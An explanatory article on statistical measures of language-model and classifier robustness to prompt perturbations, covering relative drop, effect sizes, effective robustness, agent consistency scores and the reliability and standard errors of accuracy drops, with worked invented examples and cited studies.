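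The relative drop can be calculated from totals or item by item, and the two versions can give different results. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) divides the number of right answers after the perturbation by the number before it and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 11.1% for A. Ackerman and colleagues describe the version that calculates a relative drop for each item and then averages. In that version, each of A's 13 broken answers scores 1, and answers that stay right or stay wrong score 0. The average leaves out the 3 repaired answers, whose relative drop is undefined because their baseline is zero, so the result is 13/97, or 13.4%. Anyone comparing "performance drop rates" from two papers therefore needs to check which version each one used.

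### Spread across several prompts

An evaluator who has only one perturbed version can only compare it with the original. When there are several, the usual summary is the range, which is the accuracy on the best version minus the accuracy on the worst. Romanou and colleagues report both the range and the drop from the original to the worst version. When they paraphrased questions for Llama-3.1-70B, the average drop was −0.01 points and the average range was 2.37 points. On average, the model scored about the same on the worst paraphrase as on the original wording, but the choice of paraphrase still changed the score by more than 2 points.

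A range of overall accuracies can miss changes in individual items. Suppose a model answers the first 50 of 100 questions correctly with one wording, and only the other 50 with another wording. Both accuracies are 50%, so the range is zero, although every grade has changed. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, use a measure that would catch this:

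sensitivity gap = share of items right in at least one version − share right in every version

The gap in the example is 100 points. The share of items a model answers correctly in every version is its worst-case accuracy, which is also a useful measure of how accurate the model is.

The number of versions affects these results. Goliakova and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as fluctuating if even one arrangement changed it. Suppose each new arrangement had an independent 10% chance of changing an answer. Then 10% of answers would fluctuate with one new arrangement, and 91% would with all 23 new arrangements of four options. A model can look worse just because it was tested on more versions, so every model needs to be tested on the same ones.

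Testing every arrangement of the options takes a lot of compute, but a few arrangements may be enough. Goliakova and colleagues ran ten small models on 17 tasks and compared the full fluctuation rate with the rate from a smaller set of arrangements, made by moving every option along one place at a time. This set has only as many arrangements as there are options, and its rate explained more than 90% of the variation in the full rate.

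An evaluator can also measure spread with the standard deviation of the scores on each item's versions, which is the typical distance of a score from the item's average. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) uses it alongside the relative drop and a measure based on the model's outputs. All the measures in that study showed similar trends, so the choice of measure does not always change the conclusion. An evaluator can check whether it does with little extra work by calculating several measures from the same results.

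### The share of variance due to prompts

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of the prompt, and how much from some items being harder than others. They mark each answer 1 or 0 and split the variance, a measure of how spread out these marks are, into two parts:

brittleness share = prompt variance / (prompt variance + item variance)

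If a model answers a fraction p of an item's versions correctly, the prompt variance for that item is p × (1 − p). This is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and peaks at 0.25 when it is right half the time. The prompt variance in the formula is the average of these values over all items. The item variance measures how much p differs from item to item.

The share sounds like a natural way to rank models, but two invented models show the problem:

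| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Items always right | 96% | 50% |
| Items always wrong | 0% | 40% |
| Items right half the time | 4% | 10% |
| Average accuracy | 98% | 55% |
| Prompt variance | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Total variance | 0.0196 | 0.2475 |
| Brittleness share | 51% | 10% |

Y wavers on two and a half times as many items as X, but the share of total variance that comes from wavering is five times as high for X. The total variance equals average accuracy × (1 − average accuracy), so it is small for a model that is nearly always right. X has few failures, and they come from wavering items. Y always gets so many items wrong that wavering makes up only a small part of its total variance.

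Romanou and colleagues use the share to identify the sources of variation, which is useful for designing a benchmark. But to compare how much models waver, an evaluator should use the prompt variance itself, which ranks X and Y correctly. Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half the variance of most open-weight models to prompts, and more than a quarter for the commercial models, which have less variance overall. Because the totals differ, these shares alone don't establish how much more often the open-weight models waver.

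A high share can also come from guessing. If a model guesses afresh each time it sees a question, its chance of being right is the same for every item, so over many versions nearly all the variance counts as prompt variance. Romanou and colleagues found shares above one half on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They suggest that many models are now similarly competent on these tests and differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing is another possible explanation, especially on difficult questions. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their prompt variance includes any random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound.

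### Standardised effect sizes

Researchers in medicine and psychology often convert a difference to a standard scale so that they can compare studies. Ackerman and colleagues recommend one such scale for robustness tests, Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin(√perturbed accuracy) − 2 arcsin(√baseline accuracy)

Here accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The formula works even when the baseline is zero, and reversing a change reverses the sign but not the size, so it fixes both faults found in the relative drop. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The values are −0.28 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.02 for C, which rank the models in the same order as the drop does.

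A weak model can still rank as the least sensitive when sensitivity is calculated in a better way. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Ackerman and colleagues found that Flan-T5-XXL had the lowest accuracy of seven models, scoring 13% on both the original and the perturbed questions. It also had the best average effect, 0.00.

Cohen's d divides the difference by a standard deviation:

d = (perturbed average − baseline average) / pooled standard deviation

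The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of the scores in the two conditions. When it is close to zero, even a small drop gives a large d. If a model falls by 1 point and varies by 0.1 points from run to run, its d has a magnitude of 10. For a model that falls by 10 points and varies by 5, the magnitude is only 2. Ranking by d would make the first model look five times as sensitive, although typos lower its score only a tenth as much. If a model repeats its answers exactly, the pooled standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

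In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked models to sort 200 news articles into four categories and varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. With two examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a measure similar to accuracy rose from 0.525 to 0.866. The effect size d was 10.98, while the usual threshold for a very large effect is 1.2. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the large d to near-zero variance, because the model failed so consistently without examples, and advise against reading the number literally.

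The study's explanation is probably incomplete. A d of 10.98 implies a standard deviation of about 0.03. If each article were scored as right or wrong, average scores near 0.525 and 0.866 would give a standard deviation of about 0.43 and a d of about 0.8. Judging by the study's confidence intervals, 0.03 is close to the uncertainty in the average scores. If d was calculated by dividing by that uncertainty, testing four times as many articles would roughly double it without any change in the models. The result for Gemini Flash Lite is consistent with this, because its d of 1.70 is supposedly a very large effect, yet the improvement was not statistically significant in the study's test. A reader who sees a surprisingly large d should check what the difference was divided by.

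### Change in rank

Instead of measuring how far accuracy falls, an evaluator can check how many places a model gains or loses when every model faces the same perturbation:

change in rank = rank with the perturbation − rank without it

Rank 1 is the most accurate model, so a negative number means a model has moved up. A, B and C keep their ranks under typos, so all three score zero.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2025) applied this measure to 1,174 image classifiers before and after adding random noise to the pictures. One classifier's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 58.4%, but its rank rose from 1,075th to 569th, for a score of −506. Another's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 76.2% and its rank slipped from 59th to 61st, for a score of +2. The first has the better score on this measure, although the second lost fewer points and was more accurate both with and without noise.

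Starting position explains much of this, because a model in first place cannot rise and one in last place cannot fall. The classifier in 59th place could have gained at most 58 places. The score also depends on which other models are in the test, since adding fragile models with high baselines would improve the score of every sturdier model below them.

Kim and colleagues warn against reading the score as an absolute measure of robustness, and use it to compare pairs of similar models. Even in these comparisons, a model's starting rank can distort the score. They compared two classifiers that divide images into patches of different sizes. The one with large patches scored −506 and the one with small patches −375, but their accuracy dropped by nearly the same amount, 16.5 and 16.9 points respectively. The relative drop was slightly smaller for small patches, at 21.4% against 22.0%. The classifier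 with large patches gained more places mainly because it had started 213 places lower. Kim and colleagues also trained their own models under controlled conditions and measured accuracy under noise directly, which is better evidence for their claim about patch size.

### Effective robustness

A drop of 10 points may be unusual, or it may be typical of almost any model with the same baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) built a measure to distinguish these cases in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to see how well they would do on images that differed from it. The 213 test conditions included artificial noise and new collections of photographs.

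Taori and colleagues compare two classifiers. The first one's accuracy falls from 0.80 on the standard test to 0.75 on the new images, and the second one's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is slightly more accurate on the new images, but it drops by 14 points and the first by only 5. They call the first more robust. They argue that standard accuracy is a confounder, because a model that is better in general will usually do better on the new images too.

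To remove this influence, they took 78 ordinary classifiers, trained without any technique for improving robustness, and fitted a trend that predicts accuracy on the new images from standard accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, the trend explained almost all of the variation. The measure is the distance from this trend:

effective robustness = perturbed accuracy − accuracy predicted from baseline accuracy

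Suppose the trend predicts 0.70 for the first classifier in the example and 0.82 for the second. Their effective robustness is then +5 points and −6 points. If the trend were flatter and predicted 0.74 and 0.75, both would score +1 point. Effective robustness depends on the ordinary models used to fit the trend, so a reader needs to know which models those were.

Taori and colleagues pair this with a second measure, for judging a technique that is supposed to make a model more robust:

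relative robustness = perturbed accuracy with the technique − perturbed accuracy without it

An evaluator needs both relative and effective robustness. A technique can lower a model's accuracy everywhere and still lift it above the trend, because the trend predicts lower accuracy on the new images for a model with a lower baseline. The loss would be visible in the model's relative robustness. But a technique can also raise accuracy on the new images just by making the model better in general, and an evaluator could tell this only from effective robustness.

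The two measures conflicted in the study's results for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to fool it. One test used video and counted a classifier as correct only if it was right on every frame in a group of neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But for the ResNet50 models, a common design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, which means the technique made them less accurate on this test. On a second video test, the averages were +4.9 and −0.7. No model in the study did very well on both measures.

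Training on much more data worked best for new collections of photographs, though the gains were small. Three of the better results on ImageNetV2 were +2.1, +1.5 and +1.1 points, but one classifier trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

### Problems with the trend

Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies fits poorly at the extremes. Researchers usually transform the accuracies first, either to the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, or to the probit scale, which uses the bell curve. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) justifies the probit scale by showing that a simple model of skill produces a straight line on it if the difficulty of the images in each test follows a bell curve. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), a straight line explained 98.1% of the variation on one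 image test with raw accuracies, 99.6% on the probit scale and 99.8% on the logit scale. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that the transformed scales help most when the models' accuracies cover a wide range.

A good fit does not prove that the theory behind the scale is right. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two joined straight lines fitted 66 ImageNet models as well as the probit curve did, and suggested that the curve's success may be a coincidence. Taori and colleagues themselves needed a bent line for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one particular classifier had got wrong. Models weaker than that classifier scored near chance, and accuracy rose rapidly among stronger ones.

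A trend's predictions can be badly wrong near chance. Suppose that typos reduce the odds of a right answer to 0.6 of their former value in ordinary strong models, and an evaluator applies this trend to A, B and C. The trend predicts 84.4% for A, 37.5% for B and 18.2% for C, so effective robustness is −4.4 points for A, +4.5 for B and +7.8 for C. C ranks first because the trend predicts a score for it below the 25% that C could get by guessing. To avoid this, the evaluator should include ordinary models with low baselines when fitting the trend, and should not extend it to accuracies outside those models' range.

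The choice of baseline test also matters. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, another image collection. Standard tests from the two collections led to opposite conclusions, so the paper proposes predicting accuracy from both tests at once. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch as the reference for pre-trained ones, and first confirms that the reference models follow a strong trend.

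Changing the formula can reverse a finding even when the models stay the same. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small image classifiers to imitate how a teacher model distributes its attention across an image. He uses "effective robustness" for perturbed accuracy divided by baseline accuracy, which Pathak and colleagues call "relative robustness". This ratio had a correlation of +0.978 with training time. When he instead measured robustness as the distance from a fitted trend, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on which models he used to fit the trend. Longer training had improved accuracy on the new images, but by less than the trend predicted from the improvement on the standard test. Ponnock notes that the trend was uncertain because he fitted it to at most 24 models, with baseline accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%.

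Ponnock therefore bases his main conclusions on models with nearly equal baseline accuracy, using copies saved at different points in training. When baselines are equal and above chance, the drop, relative drop, odds ratio, loss of above-chance accuracy and effective robustness all give the same order because only perturbed accuracy differs. Flip rate and instability can still give a different order because they also count changes that cancel out. Evaluators rarely have saved copies of commercial models, but they can group models with similar baselines and compare sensitivity within each group.

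## Why an unchanging poor model can come first

A weak model's accuracy can drop much less than a strong model's even when a perturbation is equally likely to spoil any right answer from either. The weak model has fewer right answers to lose and more wrong answers that the perturbation might correct. It is therefore worthwhile to compare models with similar baselines.

### Equal fragility, unequal drops

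As shares of all items, the four outcomes are:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | baseline × (1 − break rate) | baseline × break rate |
| **Wrong before** | (1 − baseline) × repair rate | (1 − baseline) × (1 − repair rate) |

The column for items that are right after the perturbation adds up to the perturbed accuracy:

perturbed accuracy = baseline × (1 − break rate) + (1 − baseline) × repair rate

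Subtracting this from the baseline gives the equation for the drop used earlier:

drop = baseline × break rate − (1 − baseline) × repair rate

The equation is only a count of items, so it holds for any model and any perturbation. Suppose that, for both a strong model and a weak one, typos turn 10% of right answers wrong and 2% of wrong answers right.

| Per 100 items | Strong model | Weak model |
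|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 90 | 20 |
| Right answers broken | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Drop | 8.8 points | 0.4 points |

The strong model's drop is 22 times as large, although its right answers are no easier to break. The drop is zero when breaks and repairs are equal in number, which happens at this baseline:

zero-drop baseline = repair rate / (break rate + repair rate) = 0.02 / 0.12 = 16.7%

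Below that, typos raise accuracy. A model that starts at 10% would gain 0.8 points and rank ahead of both models in the table.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same equation to models that repeatedly reconsider their own answers. Its two rates come from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which calls the share of right answers kept the "confidence level" and the repair rate the "critique score". If both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy moves towards the zero-drop baseline wherever it starts. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy curves, which closely matched five rounds of real self-correction. An evaluator who perturbs a test once sees only the first step, in which a model above its zero-drop baseline loses accuracy and one below it gains.

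The relative drop has the same problem. It is 9.8% for the strong model and 2% for the weak one because repaired answers offset broken ones, and it equals the break rate only when nothing is repaired. To compare how easily right answers break, an evaluator should use the break rate.

In one hardware task, repairs hid most of the loss caused by renaming. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) had two small open models write assertions, which are formal statements used to check a chip design's behavior. The names in the design code were then replaced with neutral ones such as "id_000", which leaves the right assertions unchanged apart from the names. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 206 of 295 assertions right with the original names. Renaming broke 21 of them, or 10.2%, and repaired 18 of the other 89, or 20.2%. The equation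 gives 0.698 × 0.102 − 0.302 × 0.202, a drop of only 1.0 point, even though the model lost a tenth of its right answers.

### When every item gets harder by the same amount

A perturbation can affect strong and weak models alike through equal break and repair rates, or by making every item harder by the same amount in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 0.61. If a model has a 90% chance of answering an item correctly, its odds fall from 9 to 5.46, and its chance falls to 84.5%.

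The table compares the drops that the two mechanisms produce. The values in the last column rest on the assumption that a model has the same chance of success on every item.

| Baseline accuracy | Drop with 10% broken and 2% repaired | Drop with a log-odds shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 50% | 4.0 points | 12.2 points |
| 90% | 8.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 99% | 9.9 points | 0.6 points |

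If break and repair rates are constant across models, the accuracy drop grows by 1.2 points for every 10 points of baseline accuracy, so the most accurate model always looks the most sensitive and the least accurate looks the least sensitive. If the log-odds shift is constant instead, the drop rises and then falls as baseline accuracy increases. The model at 50% has the largest drop and the model at 99% has the smallest. The model at 10% has the second-smallest drop, smaller than that of the model at 90%.

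The hump arises because a small shift lowers the chance of success by roughly the shift times p × (1 − p), where p is the original chance. That product is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%. Psychologists face a related problem when they compare how badly patients do on different tests. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, a study of schizophrenia, warns that a test is more likely to show a falsely larger deficit when people's true abilities on it are more spread out.

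This second mechanism depends on the model's chance of answering each item correctly, which average accuracy can conceal. Suppose a model has a 99% chance on half the items and a 1% chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 50%, but a shift of 0.5 lowers that by only about 0.5 points, compared with 12.2 for a model with a 50% chance on every item. The first model will therefore look very steady even though it gets about half the items wrong.

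Real perturbations change some items more than others. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to questions, the items on which a model had been uncertain tended to change more, though the correlation was modest (0.21) once they measured uncertainty and change in separate runs. The link also held in log-odds, so it didn't arise only because uncertain items had more room to change. Uncertainty did not predict whether the added text would help or hurt.

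An evaluator with enough models can plot each model's drop in accuracy against its baseline accuracy. If the drops rise steadily with the baseline, a ranking by smallest drop will largely be the accuracy ranking in reverse. If the drops are largest at middling baselines, a small drop could belong to either an excellent model or a very poor one, and the evaluator needs the baseline to tell which.

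### Five sources of false steadiness

A model's measured change under a perturbation can be small for at least five reasons other than handling the perturbation well. Each reason has a different telltale sign, and some sensitivity measures don't detect these signs at all.

| Source | What looks steady | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Scores near zero | The drop | Hardly any right answers at baseline |
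| Guessing at chance level | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy near chance and a high flip rate |
| One answer or refusal given to everything | Every answer | The same reply to questions that need different ones |
| A stable misconception | The wrong answer to a particular question | A mismatch with the answer key |
| Breaks cancelled by repairs | The drop | A high break rate |

A model that scores near zero has little room to drop. If it gets 3 of 100 items right, it can lose at most 3 points. This is the floor effect, which Zhang and colleagues suspect in GPT-4.1's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The break rate doesn't help much, because it rests on only three answers. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* explains that a test with floor or ceiling effects has little power to tell people apart. The remedy is an easier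 test, on which the model gets enough items right for a larger drop to be possible.

Suppose a model picks at random among four options each time it sees a question. It gets about 25 of 100 questions right with or without typos, so its accuracy drop is about zero. But about 19 of its 25 right answers turn wrong, and about 19 of its 75 wrong ones turn right. Its break rate and flip rate are both about 75%, so comparing its answers item by item reveals the guessing. Requiring a minimum level of success is another safeguard, which the robustness score in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* uses. A random guesser scores zero on four of the study's datasets because its performance is below 80%.

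A model that gives every question the same answer, or refuses every question, is perfectly consistent however poor its accuracy. The always-"B" model is an invented example, but there are probably real ones in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 34 models questions from six four-option benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases, and measured how often a model chose the same option for all six versions. Among the larger models, those with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (correlation 0.79). Among the smaller models, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent (correlation −0.51).

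Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may be too simple to react to rewording, but note that this doesn't explain why the models whose answers change least are also wrong most often. Their accuracy figures suggest that some small models nearly always choose the same option number. Six of these models have almost identical scores: 22% on ARC-Challenge, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU, 27% on OpenBookQA, 22% or 23% on RACE, and 25% or 26% on SciQ. If all six nearly always chose the same option, each score would be about the share of questions for which that option was right. Random guessing would not give all six a score of 22% on a benchmark with almost 12,000 questions, because chance would rarely move a score more than 1 point from 25%.

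Reordering the options can expose such a model, though paraphrasing can't. If the evaluator records the content of the chosen option instead of its letter or number, a model that always picks the second option will appear to change its answer whenever a different option moves into second place. This may partly explain why *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which reorders options, found that weaker models were less steady. Even among results with accuracy no higher than 75%, where a flip rate of 100% was mathematically possible, flip rate and accuracy had a correlation of −0.881.

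A model that refuses every request can rank first for stability, because its accuracy is zero and no typo or paraphrase will change that. It would also get a perfect result on a safety test that counted only harmful replies. An evaluator can detect such a model by including ordinary requests that a useful model should answer.

A strong model can have a stable misconception, and no measure of agreement between its answers will reveal it. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, with three variants of each, and gave a model's answers to the original and the variants a consistency score from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong results, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency score of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those, the model gave the same wrong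 answer to every variant.

Highly consistent results were still less likely to be wrong: about 6% were, compared with about 34% of the rest. But the models were highly consistent so often that most of their errors were in that group. One of the ten alterations reversed the meaning of the question, so a good model should have changed its answer on those items.

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's is a weaker check than it seems, because both models can get the same questions wrong. On the questions that both models answered, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 282 shared errors, including 159 cases in which both were consistently wrong. They would have expected about 45 shared errors if the models failed independently. An evaluator therefore needs an answer key for at least a sample of the questions.

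A model's total score can stay steady while its individual answers change, if the perturbation corrects as many answers as it breaks. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text changed GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.0 points, while its instability was 4.3%.

In Aditi's study, renaming identifiers raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy from 53.9% to 63.7%, so a ranking by signed drop would place it ahead of Qwen. But renaming broke 31 of its 159 right answers (19.5%), nearly twice Qwen's rate. Its accuracy rose because renaming also repaired 60 of its 136 wrong answers. The study used only 40 programs, and the gain could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5 to +21.6 points. The intervals for the two models' break rates also overlap.

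### The consistency of an agent that always fails

Steadiness can also mean giving the same result when nothing has changed. An evaluator measures this by running an agent several times on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score each task as follows, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

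The formula comes from p × (1 − p), the same variance as in the brittleness share. Dividing it by its maximum, 0.25, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting from 1 makes a higher score mean more consistency:

1 − p × (1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

| Successes in 10 runs | p | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

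An agent that fails every run of every task gets a consistency score of (0 − 1)² = 1, the same as an agent that never fails. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores only 0.36, so it ranks below the agent that never succeeds. This happens because the formula treats success and failure symmetrically, so swapping the two labels doesn't change the score.

The consistency score deliberately treats constant failure the same as constant success, because it is meant to provide information that accuracy doesn't. Two agents can each succeed in 60% of runs and have very different consistency scores. If the first always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, its consistency is 1. If the second has a 60% chance of success on every task, its consistency is 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the first is far easier to manage. Its operator can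 find out which tasks it fails, send those to a person, and have developers look for the fault. The second agent may fail any task in any run, so a successful trial run is weak evidence about the next one.

Even an agent that always fails is predictable in a useful way, because one short trial reveals the problem before deployment. An agent that fails one run in five could pass the same trial and then fail after it is deployed.

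The benefit of consistency depends on recognising the bad tasks in advance. This is easy when the same tasks recur, but for new tasks the operator has to know what the failures have in common. Consistency also doesn't limit the damage. An agent that issues the wrong refund to every customer with a certain type of ticket gets a consistency score of 1 on those requests, and the losses continue until someone checks the refunds against the airline's policy.

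### Stable lists of the wrong genes

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reports examples of perfect stability with poor results in scientific data analysis. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity, calculated from samples of lung tumours and the lymph nodes that drain them, and asked the models to pick out genes using only the table. The correct answers came from DESeq2, a standard statistical program that had also produced the table.

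The main tasks used different cut-offs for the false discovery rate, the share of selected genes expected to be false alarms. In the strict task, models had to select all genes with a rate at or below 0.05, and in the relaxed task, those between 0.05 and 0.10. In a third task, they had to pick the 20 genes most likely to show real effects from 127 borderline ones with rates between 0.05 and 0.15. Each model did each task ten times.

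Riasat compared lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no genes.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between runs, borderline task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with reference, borderline task | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement with reference, relaxed task | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
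| Agreement with reference, strict task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity between two versions of the prompt | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Gene names not in the table, per run of a ranking task | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On the borderline task, all three models were perfectly stable, so they would tie in a ranking by stability. But Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's shared 5 of 20 genes with it, and Claude's shared none. Gemini did much worse on the relaxed task, where its score of 0.28 is what it would get by listing all 127 borderline genes when only 35 met the condition.

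Ranking the models by how little their lists changed between the two prompts gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by agreement with the reference on the borderline task. Claude's list changed least and agreed least, while Gemini's changed most and agreed most. But the prompts were not true paraphrases, because one asked the models to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with the statistical evidence, and the other told them to go mainly by size. A good model might well return a different list for each, so the perfect similarity of Claude's lists may mean that it ignored the instruction.

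Some of the agreement scores also need careful interpretation. No gene in the table passed the strict cut-off, so the models that scored 1.00 on that task seem to have done so by correctly returning an empty list. On the borderline task, the prompt asked for a balance of effect size and statistical evidence, but the reference ranked genes by statistical evidence alone, so GPT-5.2 may have lost marks for following the prompt. The perfect stability is less impressive than it looks because Riasat set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. All the results come from one dataset.

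Claude's invented genes are the clearest failure because they are wrong whichever reference is used. In the ranking task, Claude returned 20 names per run that looked like genes but weren't in the table. Because it did this consistently, repeating the task could not reveal the problem, but checking each name against the table would have.

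## Telling a real difference in sensitivity from noise

Suppose typos lower one model's accuracy by 3 points and another's by 1 point. The second model ranks as less sensitive, but a new set of similar questions, or even a second run of the same ones, might reverse the order. Accuracy rankings can reverse too, but sensitivity rankings are usually more likely to, because models tend to differ less in their accuracy drops than in their accuracy, while the random error in both measurements is about the same size.

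### Why drops are harder to rank than levels

Psychologists call a test reliable if it ranks people consistently from one occasion to the next. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, not error. A difference between two scores is often less reliable than either score. For two scores with equal variance, Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the classical formula:

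reliability of the difference = (first reliability + second reliability − 2 × correlation) / (2 − 2 × correlation)

A typo test gives each model two scores, its accuracy without typos and its accuracy with them. If both scores have a reliability of 0.95 and they correlate at 0.90 across models, the reliability of the drop in accuracy is (0.95 + 0.95 − 1.80) / (2 − 1.80) = 0.10 / 0.20, or only 0.5.

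Suppose each score has a variance of 100 across models, of which 95 is real and 5 is error. Models that do well without typos also tend to do well with them, so subtracting one score from the other to get the drop removes most of the real variation. If the scores correlate at 0.90, the drops have a variance of only 20. The errors don't cancel, so they contribute 5 + 5 = 10. Error therefore makes up half the variance in the drops, compared with 5% of the variance in each score.

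| Correlation between the two scores | Reliability of the drop, if each score's is 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.94 | 0.17 |

AI models can easily fall near the bottom of this table. In Taori and colleagues' image tests, for example, accuracy on the standard test predicted almost all of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected one. But Mohiyeddini acknowledges that differences can be reliable if the scores themselves are reliable and the true changes vary a lot. A perturbation that sharply lowers some models' accuracy and leaves that of others unchanged can give a trustworthy ranking.

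*The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* points out that the usual formulas, including this one, assume the errors in the two scores are unrelated. When an evaluator uses the same items in both conditions, however, an unusually easy set of items raises both scores, and subtraction removes that shared error. If the errors in the example correlated at 0.5, they would add 5 to the variance of the drops instead of 10, and the reliability would rise to 0.75.

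A perturbation can have a well-established effect and still be useless for ranking models. Psychologists have found the same problem with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and are slower when the word spells a different colour. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, cite a project in which every attempt to replicate the effect succeeded. But in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, average reaction times in each condition had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, while the differences between conditions had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25. Hedge and colleagues explain that an effect replicates best when everyone shows it to a similar degree, which leaves little real variation to rank people by. Similarly, if typos lower every model's score by about 5 points, the average drop is well established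 even though the order of the drops is mostly noise.

### The standard error of a drop

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured result and the one that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. To calculate it for a drop, score each item 1 if the perturbation broke the answer, −1 if it repaired it, and 0 if the grade stayed the same. The average of these scores is the drop, and its standard error is:

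standard error = √((share broken + share repaired − drop²) / number of items)

Two invented models, M and N, take a test of 500 items. Typos turn 40 of M's right answers wrong and 25 of its wrong answers right, so its accuracy drops by 15/500, or 3.0 points. With both shares taken out of all 500 items and the drop written as a fraction, the standard error of the drop is √((0.08 + 0.05 − 0.0009) / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

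| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 40 | 30 |
| Repairs | 25 | 25 |
| Drop | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Standard error | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 95% interval for the drop | −0.1 to 6.1 | −1.9 to 3.9 |

The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the drop. Both include zero, so neither drop is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This calculation is called paired because it compares results on the same item with and without the perturbation. If M had scored 80% on one set of 500 items and 77% on a different set of 500, the standard error would have been 2.6 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

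M's drop is 2.0 points larger than N's. If the errors in the two drops are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(1.6² + 1.5²), or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to 6.3, so the data don't determine which model is more sensitive. At the same rates of breaks and repairs, the evaluator would need about 2,300 items for a 2.0-point difference to be significant, and about 4,700 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

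M and N answered the same items, so the evaluator can check the assumption of independence by subtracting N's score from M's on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences. This helps when a perturbation lowers both models' scores on the same items. It would have made little difference in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where irrelevant text affected different questions in different models.

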